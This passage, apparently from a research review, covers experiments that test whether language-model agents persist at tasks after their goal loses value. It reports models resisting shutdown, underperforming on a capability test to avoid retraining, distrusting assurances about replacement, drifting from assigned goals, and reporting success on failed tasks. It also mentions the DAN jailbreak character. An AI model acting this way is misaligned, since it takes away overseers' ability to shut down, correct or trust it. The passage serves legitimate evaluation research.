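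The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its version of the quiz and found that they worked less well than its own prompts. The stricter scoring can't explain this, because the team used it for both sets of prompts. Thorstad points out that DeepMind's prompts told models to comply and also how to do so. An agent that accepts the shutdown but doesn't know what to do next may look disobedient, especially under strict scoring.

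A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot made the reverse comparison, using Palisade's code and its more lenient measure. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, it never resisted in another 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The participant changed several parts of the prompt at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Nobody in these comparisons tested DeepMind's full wording on Grok 4, the model in which resistance would have been hardest to prevent.

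Another rewrite of the prompt supports a slightly different explanation. A commentator on Palisade's first results suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden grader would score the finished quiz, as graders do during training. The new prompt said that once a shutdown notice arrived, points would come from the shutdown and no longer from the quiz. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted shutdown, and a third OpenAI model resisted once. The results for two of these models are weaker evidence because the commentator had adjusted the prompt while testing them. Still, stating what earns points worked about as well as stating which instruction comes first, so obedience and grade-seeking are again hard to tell apart.

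### What does obeying a clearer order show?

Critics replied that the DeepMind team had answered the wrong question. The critics had always wanted to know whether a model would work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal, and act on that, rather than whether it would disobey a sufficiently explicit order. A model could reason this way and still obey, because for now it gives explicit orders more weight. On this view, adding a sentence about shutdown fixes one case but leaves the reasoning in place for all the cases that nobody thought to mention.

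One of the DeepMind researchers accepted part of this. A model with a quiz to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off during the quiz, and that reason together with instruction-following explains all the results. The model might also have a general wish to survive, but the results are no longer evidence for one because they can be explained without it. The critic answered that this was exactly the concern, because almost any goal gives a model the same reason to stay on. The researcher thinks the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, another line in the prompt can limit it, whereas a goal learned in training would persist across tasks.

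Both sides therefore agree that the resistance may well have been goal-directed. They disagree about whether it says anything about goals beyond the quiz. The last row of DeepMind's table bears on this more directly than the clearer orders do, because there the quiz had ended and staying on could no longer help to finish it. In the terms of the planning equation, write

Q(stay on) = P(finish | on) × R(finish) + S

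where R(finish) is the value of finishing the quiz and S is whatever staying on is worth for its own sake. Submitting the answers removes the first term and leaves S. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, which is what one would expect if staying on had only been a means to an end.

However, the agent had also just received an order to shut down, and nothing else in its instructions conflicted with that order. Full compliance shows only that S was smaller than the weight the agent gave to the order. The vouchers had the same problem. A better test of S would let the agent finish the quiz and then tell it that the machine can stay on or shut down, whichever the agent prefers.

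In Palisade's early experiments, a warning that the model would never run again increased resistance in every model tested. A similar threat had no effect in DeepMind's version and made little difference in the commentator's. The stakes may affect behaviour mainly when the instructions don't specify what takes priority. Models may also have treated such a dramatic warning as fiction and acted out whichever response the prompt suggested.

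### A consequence mistaken for a request

The models in the shutdown quiz received an order, but in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe models that seem to have treated a statement of consequences as one. The researchers told a model that they were evaluating whether it could be deployed, and gave it an arithmetic test. A documentation file said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its abilities removed by further training. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%.

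Gerson and Aditya found that R1's reasoning often quoted the sentence about deployment and concluded that the user wanted a low score. These models might therefore have been trying to do what the user wanted rather than protecting themselves. Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence, lengthened the file and moved the consequences to a list of changes at the end, with a note that the policy still applied but that models would not see it during the evaluation. The share of low scores fell to 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3.

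This case is the closest of these to reading "Blue vouchers are now worthless" as an instruction to stop, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Moving the consequences to the end of a longer file also made them easier to overlook, and a model that attended to them less would have had less reason to protect itself. Keeping the consequences prominent and adding "Please score as high as you can" would better separate these explanations, although the added sentence would itself be an instruction.

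### The position of the instruction

Palisade's finding about system messages suggests that an agent may rank instructions partly by where they appear. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Position, Role or Label?* with 14 open-weight models and nearly 1.9 million replies. They gave agents conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name, and kept the text of each instruction fixed while changing its place in the conversation, the type of message it appeared in and the label identifying whose instruction it was.

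When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model usually followed the later instructions, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was a labelled message from the user, whether reasoning mode was on or off. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Palisade's result therefore seems less specific to shutdown, though neither study explains why it happens.

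Other models may behave differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models given conflicting instructions, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by the instruction's source. The instructions concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, so the results may not predict what an agent does when it has to abandon a task.

Suppose the warehouse agent's system message is "Sort returned parcels whenever boxes run low", and the user later writes "Blue vouchers are now worthless." Suppose also that the agent gives no weight to vouchers and takes the user's message as an order to stop. If the model behind it favours later messages, the agent stops, and the experimenter concludes that it is goal-directed. If the model favours the system message, the agent keeps sorting, and the experimenter concludes that it has a habit. Both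 conclusions are wrong, because the agent gives no weight to vouchers in either case and only its ranking of the two messages differs.

To check for this, the experimenter can put the job description in the system message in some runs and in a user message in others, and place it before or after the news about the vouchers. If the persistence rate changes a lot with these arrangements, much of the persistence probably reflects how the agent ranks its instructions. The agent probably won't mention the conflict. In the main comparisons by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies that chose a side mentioned one.

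### Noticing a message and acting on it

An agent may also continue because it has overlooked the notice that its task has ended or changed. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents carry out a harmless check of a server, such as its disk and memory use. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that the agent should stop. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, ran further commands in all 40 trials.

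In half of these trials the notice was a message in the conversation, and the agent's final report always acknowledged it. In the other half it was at the end of a command's output, and no report mentioned it. Munirathinam thinks the agents read the output for the numbers they needed and ignored the rest. They may have seen the notice without reporting it, but an experimenter would find that hard to distinguish from missing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 80% of runs with the same set-up.

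In the log-file test, a busy agent may skim past the news about what its vouchers will buy. Asking fresh copies of the agent what the vouchers will buy does not fully solve this, because the question prompts them to check the log. They could all answer correctly even if the agent doing the sorting had missed the news. The experimenter could instead put the news in an entry that the agent needs for its next step, such as the shop's price list when it is about to buy boxes.

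Agents can also disbelieve an announcement. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, some models facing replacement distrusted the assurance that their successor had the same goals. Had they believed it, they would have had one less reason to resist.

Whether an agent had already started work may also matter. When a notice at login said that automated agents should not use the server, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all five trials. With the same notice, but a system message adding that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew every time. The models differed in whether they gave more weight to the notice or to the owner's permission.

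### Permission to stop

If agents persist because they think they have to finish, telling them that they may stop should help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests this with more recent models on 97 multi-stage analytical tasks. Sometimes an earlier stage has failed in a way that makes the next one pointless, and the agent should stop; otherwise it should continue. In one version, the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing without a valid basis would earn no credit.

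With these instructions, which permitted stopping, GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 79% of the cases that called for it, up from 23%, but correctly continued in 67% of the cases where it should have, down from 82%. If we assume that every error was either a failure to stop or an unnecessary stop, then without permission the model continued in 82% of the cases where it should have and 77% of those where it should not have, a difference of 5 percentage points. With permission, it continued in 67% and 21% of them, a difference of 46 points. Pressure to finish had therefore kept the model from showing most of its ability to distinguish the two kinds of cases.

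Similarly, Agent C in the earlier invented example kept doing useless work until the user said that nobody needed it done. The comparison also shows why an experimenter has to give the same permission whether the vouchers are good or worthless, since permission alone made GPT-6 Astra more likely to stop. However, the instructions also specified which kind of continuation would earn no credit, which gave the model information about how it would be graded.

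Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 agents still stopped correctly in less than half of the cases that called for it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro remained at 23%. The agents may not recognise that a stage has failed, or they may have a tendency to continue that a sentence about credit does not change.

### When users change their minds

Most users who interrupt an agent want to correct it and have it carry on. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) simulated such interruptions in 165 tasks on websites, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. Usually about 60% of the way through a task, a message from the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement (called a "retraction" in the paper).

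A retraction resembles an announced devaluation of one part of a task. If a customer asks for gift wrapping and then says it isn't needed, the agent should stop looking for wrapping paper but still send the parcel. Zou and colleagues scored each run against what the user finally wanted. For comparison, they ran the same tasks without telling the agent that the requirement had been dropped. The success rates below are calculated from their task counts.

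| Model | Without the retraction | With the retraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 52% | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 38% | 20 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16% | 30% | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 39% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 13% | 19% | 7 points |

All six models made some use of the message. But Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded in 30% of tasks without the message, either because the extra requirement made no difference to the answer or because the agent had ignored it from the start. Its 52% success rate with the message therefore overstates how much it responded to the change. The gap was much wider when the user corrected a mistake, with the same model succeeding in 2% of tasks without the message and 54% with it.

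The failures are harder to interpret. Opus failed in 48% of the tasks even with the retraction, but it may not always have been following the old requirement. The tasks are difficult, and it may have failed to navigate the website. Zou and colleagues do conclude that agents often continue with outdated assumptions. In one of their examples, a user comparing travel times adds a new starting point. The agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the map's search form, then reports times for the wrong route.

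That agent had no apparent attachment to the old starting point. Its later steps depended on something its earlier action had left on the website. The same could happen in the warehouse if the agent had already loaded fifty parcels onto a conveyor before the announcement. Counting sorted parcels would then make the agent appear to persist, even if it never decided to sort another one. Experimenters should therefore count decisions made after the announcement and start the test with an empty conveyor.

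In all of these conditions, the user evidently wants the agent to act on the change, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether the agent is obeying the user or responding to lost value, though its purpose doesn't require that distinction.

### Telling a model that the reward has moved

An older set of tasks avoids the problem of orders by giving the model no way to stop. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned experiments on human planning into short written puzzles. In one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50, so the best choice is room 2. The model then reads that "you" are dropped into room 3, enter room 5 and find 100 dollars there, while room 6 has the same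 amount as before. It must then say which room to choose, back in the lobby, to make the most money.

The answer is now room 1, although nobody has walked from the lobby to the 100 dollars. The model has to combine the old route with the new value, much as the rats did with the lever and the food. GPT-4 scored an average of 0.67 out of 1 on such changes of reward, GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and Google's Bard scored 0.14. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on a related set in which a change of reward required a new overall plan. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had little ability to plan with a map of their surroundings.

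Because the model has to choose a room, it can't pass by treating the news as an order to stop. The question also says that the aim is to make money, which leaves little doubt about what the user wants. But because the goal is given, the task can't show what a model values, only whether it can work out a route to that goal. The task is still useful as a preliminary check, since an agent that can't solve it may persist in a devaluation test out of confusion.

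Those scores are now only of historical interest. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open-weight models two facts, such as that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, and asked about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably inferred it, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. A current agent should have no trouble combining "sorting earns blue vouchers" with "blue vouchers buy nothing".

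However, an agent may not combine the two facts unprompted. Qin and colleagues altered models' internal activity and found that the models mostly stored the two facts as separate links and joined them when a question required it. These models were answering questions rather than performing tasks, so the finding may not carry over to agents. If it does, an agent could have stored both facts about the vouchers and still go on sorting because nothing in its task required it to combine them.

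## Experiments in which agents must notice the change for themselves

An experimenter can test whether an agent will combine two facts unprompted by giving it a task that goes wrong if it doesn't. The agent learns one way of working, then circumstances change without an announcement, and it has to discover the change in a figure, a log or a tool definition. This removes the announcement that makes other devaluation tests so hard to interpret, but an agent that carries on as before may have missed the change.

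### Profit as a temporary means

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The agent's overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But it first had to maximise profit until the firm managed $5 billion, because a firm of that size could make large environmental investments. Profit was therefore a means to the environmental goal. Once the firm reached $5 billion, the agent had to ignore profit and invest only to reduce emissions.

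The experimenters did not tell the agent when the change happened. Each quarter the agent had to call a tool that returned the firm's total assets, and in one run the figure rose from $4.75 billion to $5.33 billion. The experimenters had fixed the quarter of the change in advance, so the agent's purchases did not affect it. They varied the length of the profit phase from 2 to 64 quarters and scored the ten quarters that followed. Stocks in polluting companies grew much faster than green stocks, so the agent could not pursue both goals at once.

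An agent can fail here by buying more polluting stocks or by keeping the ones it already has. The score for drift through action compares its purchases with those of a baseline agent that had only the emissions goal and no profit phase:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that an agent invests in low-emission stocks, b stands for the baseline agent and e for the agent under test. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget this way and the tested agent 60%, the drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score for drift through inaction compares what the two agents still hold at the end:

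drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio in the polluting stocks that suited the profit goal. A negative result counts as zero, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, although half of them included complaints from investors and staff about poor returns. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without such complaints. In general, longer profit phases led to more drift, and drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Without the complaints, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost exactly what it should have, but it kept more of its old polluting stocks after longer profit phases.

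Purchases are a better measure than holdings for a devaluation test. Buying another polluting stock is a new decision to pursue profit, like sorting another parcel. Keeping an old one may involve no decision, because each quarter's message lists stocks to buy and doesn't prompt the agent to sell. Old stocks are more like the parcels already on the conveyor when the news about the vouchers arrives.

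A published transcript shows an agent failing in both ways. The agent writes that it is now in the emissions phase, but about 56% of its invested money is in polluting companies. It then tries to put half of its new budget into two oil companies, citing their higher returns. The purchase doesn't go through, but only because neither stock is on sale that quarter.

### The rule was already in the prompt

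When the firm reaches $5 billion, the agent sees the figure but receives no new instruction. If it then stops pursuing profit, it can't be reacting to a word like "worthless" or to a fresh hint from a user. But it may still be following the system message, which says before the first trade that the agent must switch goals immediately when the firm reaches the target, and that nobody will tell it when to do so. An agent can obey this rule without caring about emissions or working out that profit has served its purpose, just as it could obey the order "Sort parcels until the storeroom holds 500 boxes, then stop" in a warehouse.

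Arike and colleagues assumed that a rational agent would sell its polluting stocks once it returned to the emissions goal. To make sure that agents understood this, they added an instruction to the system message to "sell all stocks in your portfolio that generate comparatively high emissions". Drift through inaction therefore measures whether an agent carries out an instruction it received many quarters earlier. This suits a study of whether agents stick to assigned goals, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent has come to value profit for its own sake.

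An experiment closer to devaluation would leave out both instructions. The system message could say that the firm needs $5 billion to qualify for large environmental deals and that more money brings no further advantage. The agent would then have to work out for itself that it should stop pursuing profit.

### Newer models and inherited histories

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models and swapped the two goals. The agent first had to reduce the firm's emissions to below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most of them then drifted little. The exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latter whether or not it reasoned before acting.

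In one transcript, Qwen3-235B writes that profit is now its only objective and identifies two green stocks as "prime candidates for sale". It then keeps them because it has "no explicit sell orders", although its system message allowed it to sell old investments that no longer suited its goal. This agent shows no sign of wanting green stocks for their own sake. It seems to have kept them because it was waiting for an order, so an inclination to follow instructions can lead an agent to continue its old behavior as well as to stop it.

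Menon and colleagues also tested models on a history that another model had produced. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and the ten quarters after it, and a newer model then took over for another ten. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the green stocks they had inherited.

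The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency department. There, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task helped, since it requires fewer tools and leaves less doubt about what to do.

A model that takes over such a history has never pursued the old goal itself. If it continues to pursue that goal, it must have picked this up from reading the text, so its persistence cannot be a habit formed through its own rewarded actions.

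### A silent change of instructions

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions without telling it. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the system message to ask for minimal emissions and had the same model trade for ten more. They counted it as having adopted the new goal if its drift from the profit goal averaged more than 0.8. For an agent that has invested all its money, this means holding more than 80% of it in green stocks.

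The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not reason before acting. When it did reason, it usually adopted the new goal. In one of these runs it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell all its polluting stocks.

That reaction makes sense, because the context contains an instruction to minimise emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the model apparently did the reverse. Nothing in the context shows that the instruction was changed, so the model has to choose between its instructions and its record.

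Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the new goal or chosen to ignore it. Qwen3-235B doesn't generally disregard system messages. When a user openly contradicted the system message at the start of a run, it followed the system message more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, which always did. Its own trading record may therefore have influenced it more than the edited instruction did, although messages complaining about poor returns also made it favour profit more.

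In the reversal test, the experimenters replaced one instruction with another without announcing the change. This is still a test of instruction-following, because a model that switches may just be following the new instruction.

### Copying as a rival to habit and value

Language models tend to continue patterns. If a context contains forty rounds of sorting parcels, the model may sort again because repetition in text usually continues. Such copying requires neither past reward, as a habit does, nor an outcome that the agent values, as goal-directed action does. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents imitate their own earlier responses, and do so more in longer contexts even when the situation is otherwise identical.

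Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the history of the profit phase in several ways.

| Change to the history | Result |
|---|---|
| One message of the same length, repeating a single piece of text, replaced the whole phase | Much less drift in nearly every case |
| Random strings replaced the agent's messages and tool results, but the user's messages stayed | Drift rose with the number of replaced rounds |
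| The experimenters emptied the context but kept the portfolio and the system message | Almost no drift through action, and no clear rise in drift through inaction after longer phases |

The first result suggests that the amount of text between the instructions and the test explains little of the drift. The experiment with random strings tests copying most directly. The strings earned no profit and expressed no goal, so the agent had no reason to value them and no reward that could form a habit. An agent that copied them would write gibberish instead of placing trades, and would get the highest possible drift score.

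Models that had drifted more in the ordinary version also tended to drift more here. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A context full of gibberish might also confuse a model in other ways.

Emptying the context shows that a complicated portfolio doesn't cause the drift. But it can't distinguish copying from a preference for profit that the agent acquired during the first phase, because an empty context would remove both.

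*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) isolated copying more cleanly. In one condition, a user told the model to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then inserted up to 50 rounds in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", and asked another question. Nobody had rewarded the answer "EU", and the model had never given it.

In this condition and four similar ones with fixed answers, 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average was 43% when the answers varied, as in translation or programming tasks. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 64% with fixed answers and from 57% to 92% with varied ones.

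The warehouse agent may be especially prone to copying, because it writes nearly the same command each time it sorts a parcel. Copying also complicates any attempt to reproduce the effect that long training has on rats, because more training rounds within one context give the agent more examples to copy. Persistence could therefore increase with training even if no habit forms.

To check for copying, an experimenter could give some agents a history with just as many sorting commands but no vouchers. If these agents keep sorting at the same rate as the rewarded agents, past reward is probably not why the rewarded agents continue. The earlier test of offering a new job that pays in vouchers would also help, because an agent that is only copying its history has no reason to take the job.

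### Tools that change without notice

Tests of tools that change silently give the clearest evidence that experience can stop agents from noticing a change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models short tasks with a calendar, a task list and an email service. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar then renames the field "guests" without notice. If the agent uses the old name for its next meeting, the calendar accepts the request as usual but saves the meeting with no participants.

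Xu and colleagues compared agents that had completed an earlier task on the old version with agents that had used the current version and agents with no experience. The table shows how often each group completed the final task correctly.

| Where agents could learn about the current version | No experience | Current version | Old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
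| Only the documentation gives the current field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool's definition also lists the current field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only the documentation explains a number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

Agents could always find the documentation with one search. When only the documentation listed the current fields, every agent without experience consulted it before making a change. In each condition with complete documentation, at most 6% of agents with experience consulted it. In those conditions, agents with outdated experience failed 348 times and reported success in 347 of those cases.

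These agents had no reason to prefer the word "attendees" itself. They were trying to invite people, and because they did not check their method, they kept using it after it stopped working. More experience lowered their success rate from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. An experimenter who saw only the repeated actions could easily mistake this pattern for a habit that grows stronger with training.

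A new version number and a notice that the service had changed, which pointed to the documentation but didn't explain the change, raised success only from 46% to 50%. When Xu and colleagues put the current documentation in the message that set the task, success rose to 99%, but the same text in the system message or the tool's description raised it only to 54% or 55%. News about blue vouchers might similarly have a much larger effect in the message the agent is currently answering than in a background document.

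Telling agents to check the saved result and correct any errors raised their success rate to 91%, but they then needed an average of 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still valid.

Only the way to invite the participants had changed, and the participants still mattered, so this was not a devaluation test. In the planning equation, the change lowers the probability P that an action brings about the outcome and leaves the outcome's value R unchanged. An agent that fails to notice a change in P could also fail to notice a change in R, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

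When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time, because they copied the checking step too. Without that step, they succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. An experimenter who writes the sorting rounds for the agent may therefore get a different persistence rate from one who lets the agent earn its own vouchers.

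*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used a design that would suit devaluation tests well. Agents chose between groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked reliably at a time. Ye copied each run at certain points and continued it in three versions. In two versions a different group became the reliable one, and in the third nothing changed. The three versions had identical histories up to that point, so any later differences had to come from the change or from chance. An experimenter could branch a warehouse run in the same way just before the shop stops accepting blue vouchers.

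Ye's agents could learn from failed calls, which a proper devaluation test would prevent. Their apparent rigidity also depended partly on instructions. Ye measured accuracy as the probability that calls sampled from the period after each change all went to the reliable group. When Ye told agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15.

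### When failure to notice looks like persistence

An indirect cue avoids two of the main problems with an announcement because it contains no alarming word and no new instruction. But an agent that misses the cue will behave just like one that notices it and continues anyway.

The agent's written reasoning may not show which of these happened. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examines 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task after experimenters altered its inputs, although it had succeeded with the original inputs. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong.

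Agents can also see an important fact and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes an agent that listed a command called "solution" among its options but moved on without looking at it. Agents generally used the full solution to a task when experimenters put it in the prompt, so they were able to follow it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that agents often encountered evidence that the environment had changed but failed to work out the cause. *STT-Arena* (2026) reports that agents kept retrying a blocked route without first checking their surroundings.

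### Asking a separate copy

Asking an agent what it knows can change what it does next. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal. In at least one case, answering led GPT-4o to notice polluting stocks that it should have sold, and it recommended selling them. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Asking raised GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction by 23 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

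Unlike a rat, a language model can be copied, so the experimenter can question it about the vouchers without disturbing the test. She saves the context after the news has appeared, just before the agent's next decision, and makes two copies. One continues the task and never sees the question. The other answers the question and is then discarded.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *AdaExploreBench*. Their agents had to discover a hidden rule that determined the best action, and the rule later changed without notice. The researchers asked agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end, but kept these questions and answers out of the context the agents used for the task. In 36.3% of eligible runs, the two descriptions were identical. Those agents had not worked out that the rule had changed, so their outdated choices are not evidence that they preferred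 the old way of working.

In the warehouse, the experimenter should ask about the changed fact, for example "What can you buy with ten blue vouchers today?", without mentioning sorting or asking what the agent plans to do. The copy should have no access to tools, so that it can't look up something the original agent never read. The experimenter should also ask copies from runs in which the vouchers are still good, in case the question itself leads copies to think the vouchers have become worthless.

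| The copy's answer | The original stops sorting | The original keeps sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Blue vouchers buy nothing | It may be responding to the loss of value | It may want vouchers, have a habit, be copying, have another reason to sort, or have failed to use the fact |
| Blue vouchers still buy boxes | Something else probably stopped it | It probably missed the news |

A single answer can be a lucky guess, so questioning several copies of each run is better. But the question may lead a copy to an entry that the original agent overlooked, so k, the share of copies that answer correctly, is best treated as an upper limit on the share of original agents that noticed the news.

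This limit is still useful. Suppose that agents which miss the news persist as often as agents whose vouchers are still good. The average effect among agents that noticed is then at least

[P(valuable) − P(worthless)] / k

where P is the persistence rate. In an invented example, agents persist in 90% of runs with good vouchers and 60% with worthless ones, and half the copies know that the vouchers are worthless. The raw effect is 30 percentage points, but the effect among agents that noticed is at least 30 / 0.5 = 60 points. If only 40% of the original agents noticed, it is 75 points. An experimenter who ignored failures to notice would greatly underestimate how much these agents respond to value.

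Some agents will keep sorting even though their copies know that the vouchers are worthless. A third copy can help explain why. It continues the task like the original, but the fact appears in text it must deal with at its next step. This text should come from the software, for example as a line on the shop's order form, not from the user. If this copy stops, the original probably had the information and failed to use it. If it also keeps sorting, copying, habit or a wish for vouchers becomes a more likely explanation.

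## Experiments that change value without changing the text

In every test so far, the agent has learned about the vouchers from something in its context, and it can interpret almost any text as a hint. An experimenter can avoid this by giving exactly the same text to two agents, one unchanged and one that she has trained further or whose internal activity she alters while it reads. Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation test of this kind in November 2026. Nobody had run it at that time, but experiments designed for other purposes show how parts of it could work and where it could go wrong.

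### A machine version of the rat experiment

The experimenter starts with two identical copies of an agent that earns rewards by giving particular responses to particular cues, and trains one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by announcing the change or by adding a training phase in which the reward drops to zero without notice. As with the rats, the agents get no feedback during the final test.

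Rats differ before an experiment begins, but copies of a model differ only because of chance and what the experimenter did to them. A model can also start a new conversation without any earlier context, so only changes to its weights persist. A change in reward that no text reports can affect the model only through its weights.

Schulz and Scheuber want to use the design to choose between two explanations of compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients may have weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits, and these explanations predict different things about an agent that keeps responding after devaluation.

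| Explanation | After short and long training | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists about equally | Poor | Still persists |
| Strong habit | Persists only after long training | Good | Stops persisting |

Silencing means switching off the part of the network that leads straight from the cue to the response. Schulz and Scheuber rely on this test most, because the agent reads the same text with and without silencing, so the text can't explain any difference in its responses. But the test only works if that part can be separated from the rest of the network, and the components of current models are usually too entangled for that.

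An agent that has come to want the outcome for its own sake fits neither row. It should know which response earns what, and it should keep responding after silencing because its reason for responding is intact. Researchers could use the same test to look for this combination.

### Forecasts and told copies

An agent may simply reproduce what it has read about devaluation experiments. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from training text and propose two controls for it.

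One control is to show the text that the agent received to at least two models from other developers and ask them to predict the result, once for a person who had read it and once for a model. A copy of the agent would share its weights, so a matching prediction might only mean that one model had answered the same question twice. The experimenter words the question in several ways and decides beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match. If the predictions match the result, the experiment can't show whether the agent changed or just continued a familiar story.

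Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict the results of a published experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. The models predicted both changes, including their size. GPT-4 may still have had a state resembling anxiety, because a model with such a state would give the same answers. A failed forecast is also ambiguous. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted. They treat this as a reason to examine the model's internals, since errors by the forecasters could explain the gap.

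Forecasters need text to read, and training leaves none in the agent's context. For changes in the weights, Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a told copy, the same model before training, with the training history in its context. In the warehouse, the told copy would read that it had sorted parcels for blue vouchers several hundred times and that the vouchers had then stopped paying, and it would take the same test as the trained agent. If both behave alike, a description is enough to produce the result, and the experimenter can't claim that experience did anything more.

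If only the trained agent shows the effect, its training probably did something that the description can't do. The experimenter must first check that the told copy can use such a description in some other task, since a small model may not be able to. Even then, reading about a history and going through it may affect a model differently, so Schulz and Scheuber consider this weaker evidence than a failed forecast.

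Neither control fully accounts for characters that a model has learned from text. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study that rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad advice. In its reasoning, the model began to refer more often to DAN, a character that users had invented to get chatbots to drop their safety rules. Rewards for sorting might similarly strengthen a model's tendency to play a dutiful clerk who keeps sorting whatever happens to the vouchers. The experimenter could check for this by telling a copy that hasn't been trained on sorting to play such a clerk and seeing whether it persists in the same way.

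These controls are rare. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or produced a comparable state in one. No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation. In nine studies the problem did not arise, because the agents were never trained on text or because every condition used the same input. In 13 studies the published data supported another explanation of the result. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the result.

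Two language models classified the 43 studies and agreed on 41, but no person checked their work. The audit also covers psychiatric claims, so it can't show how often researchers have tried devaluation. Still, none of the experiments described below took an outcome that a language model had learned to work for and made it worthless.

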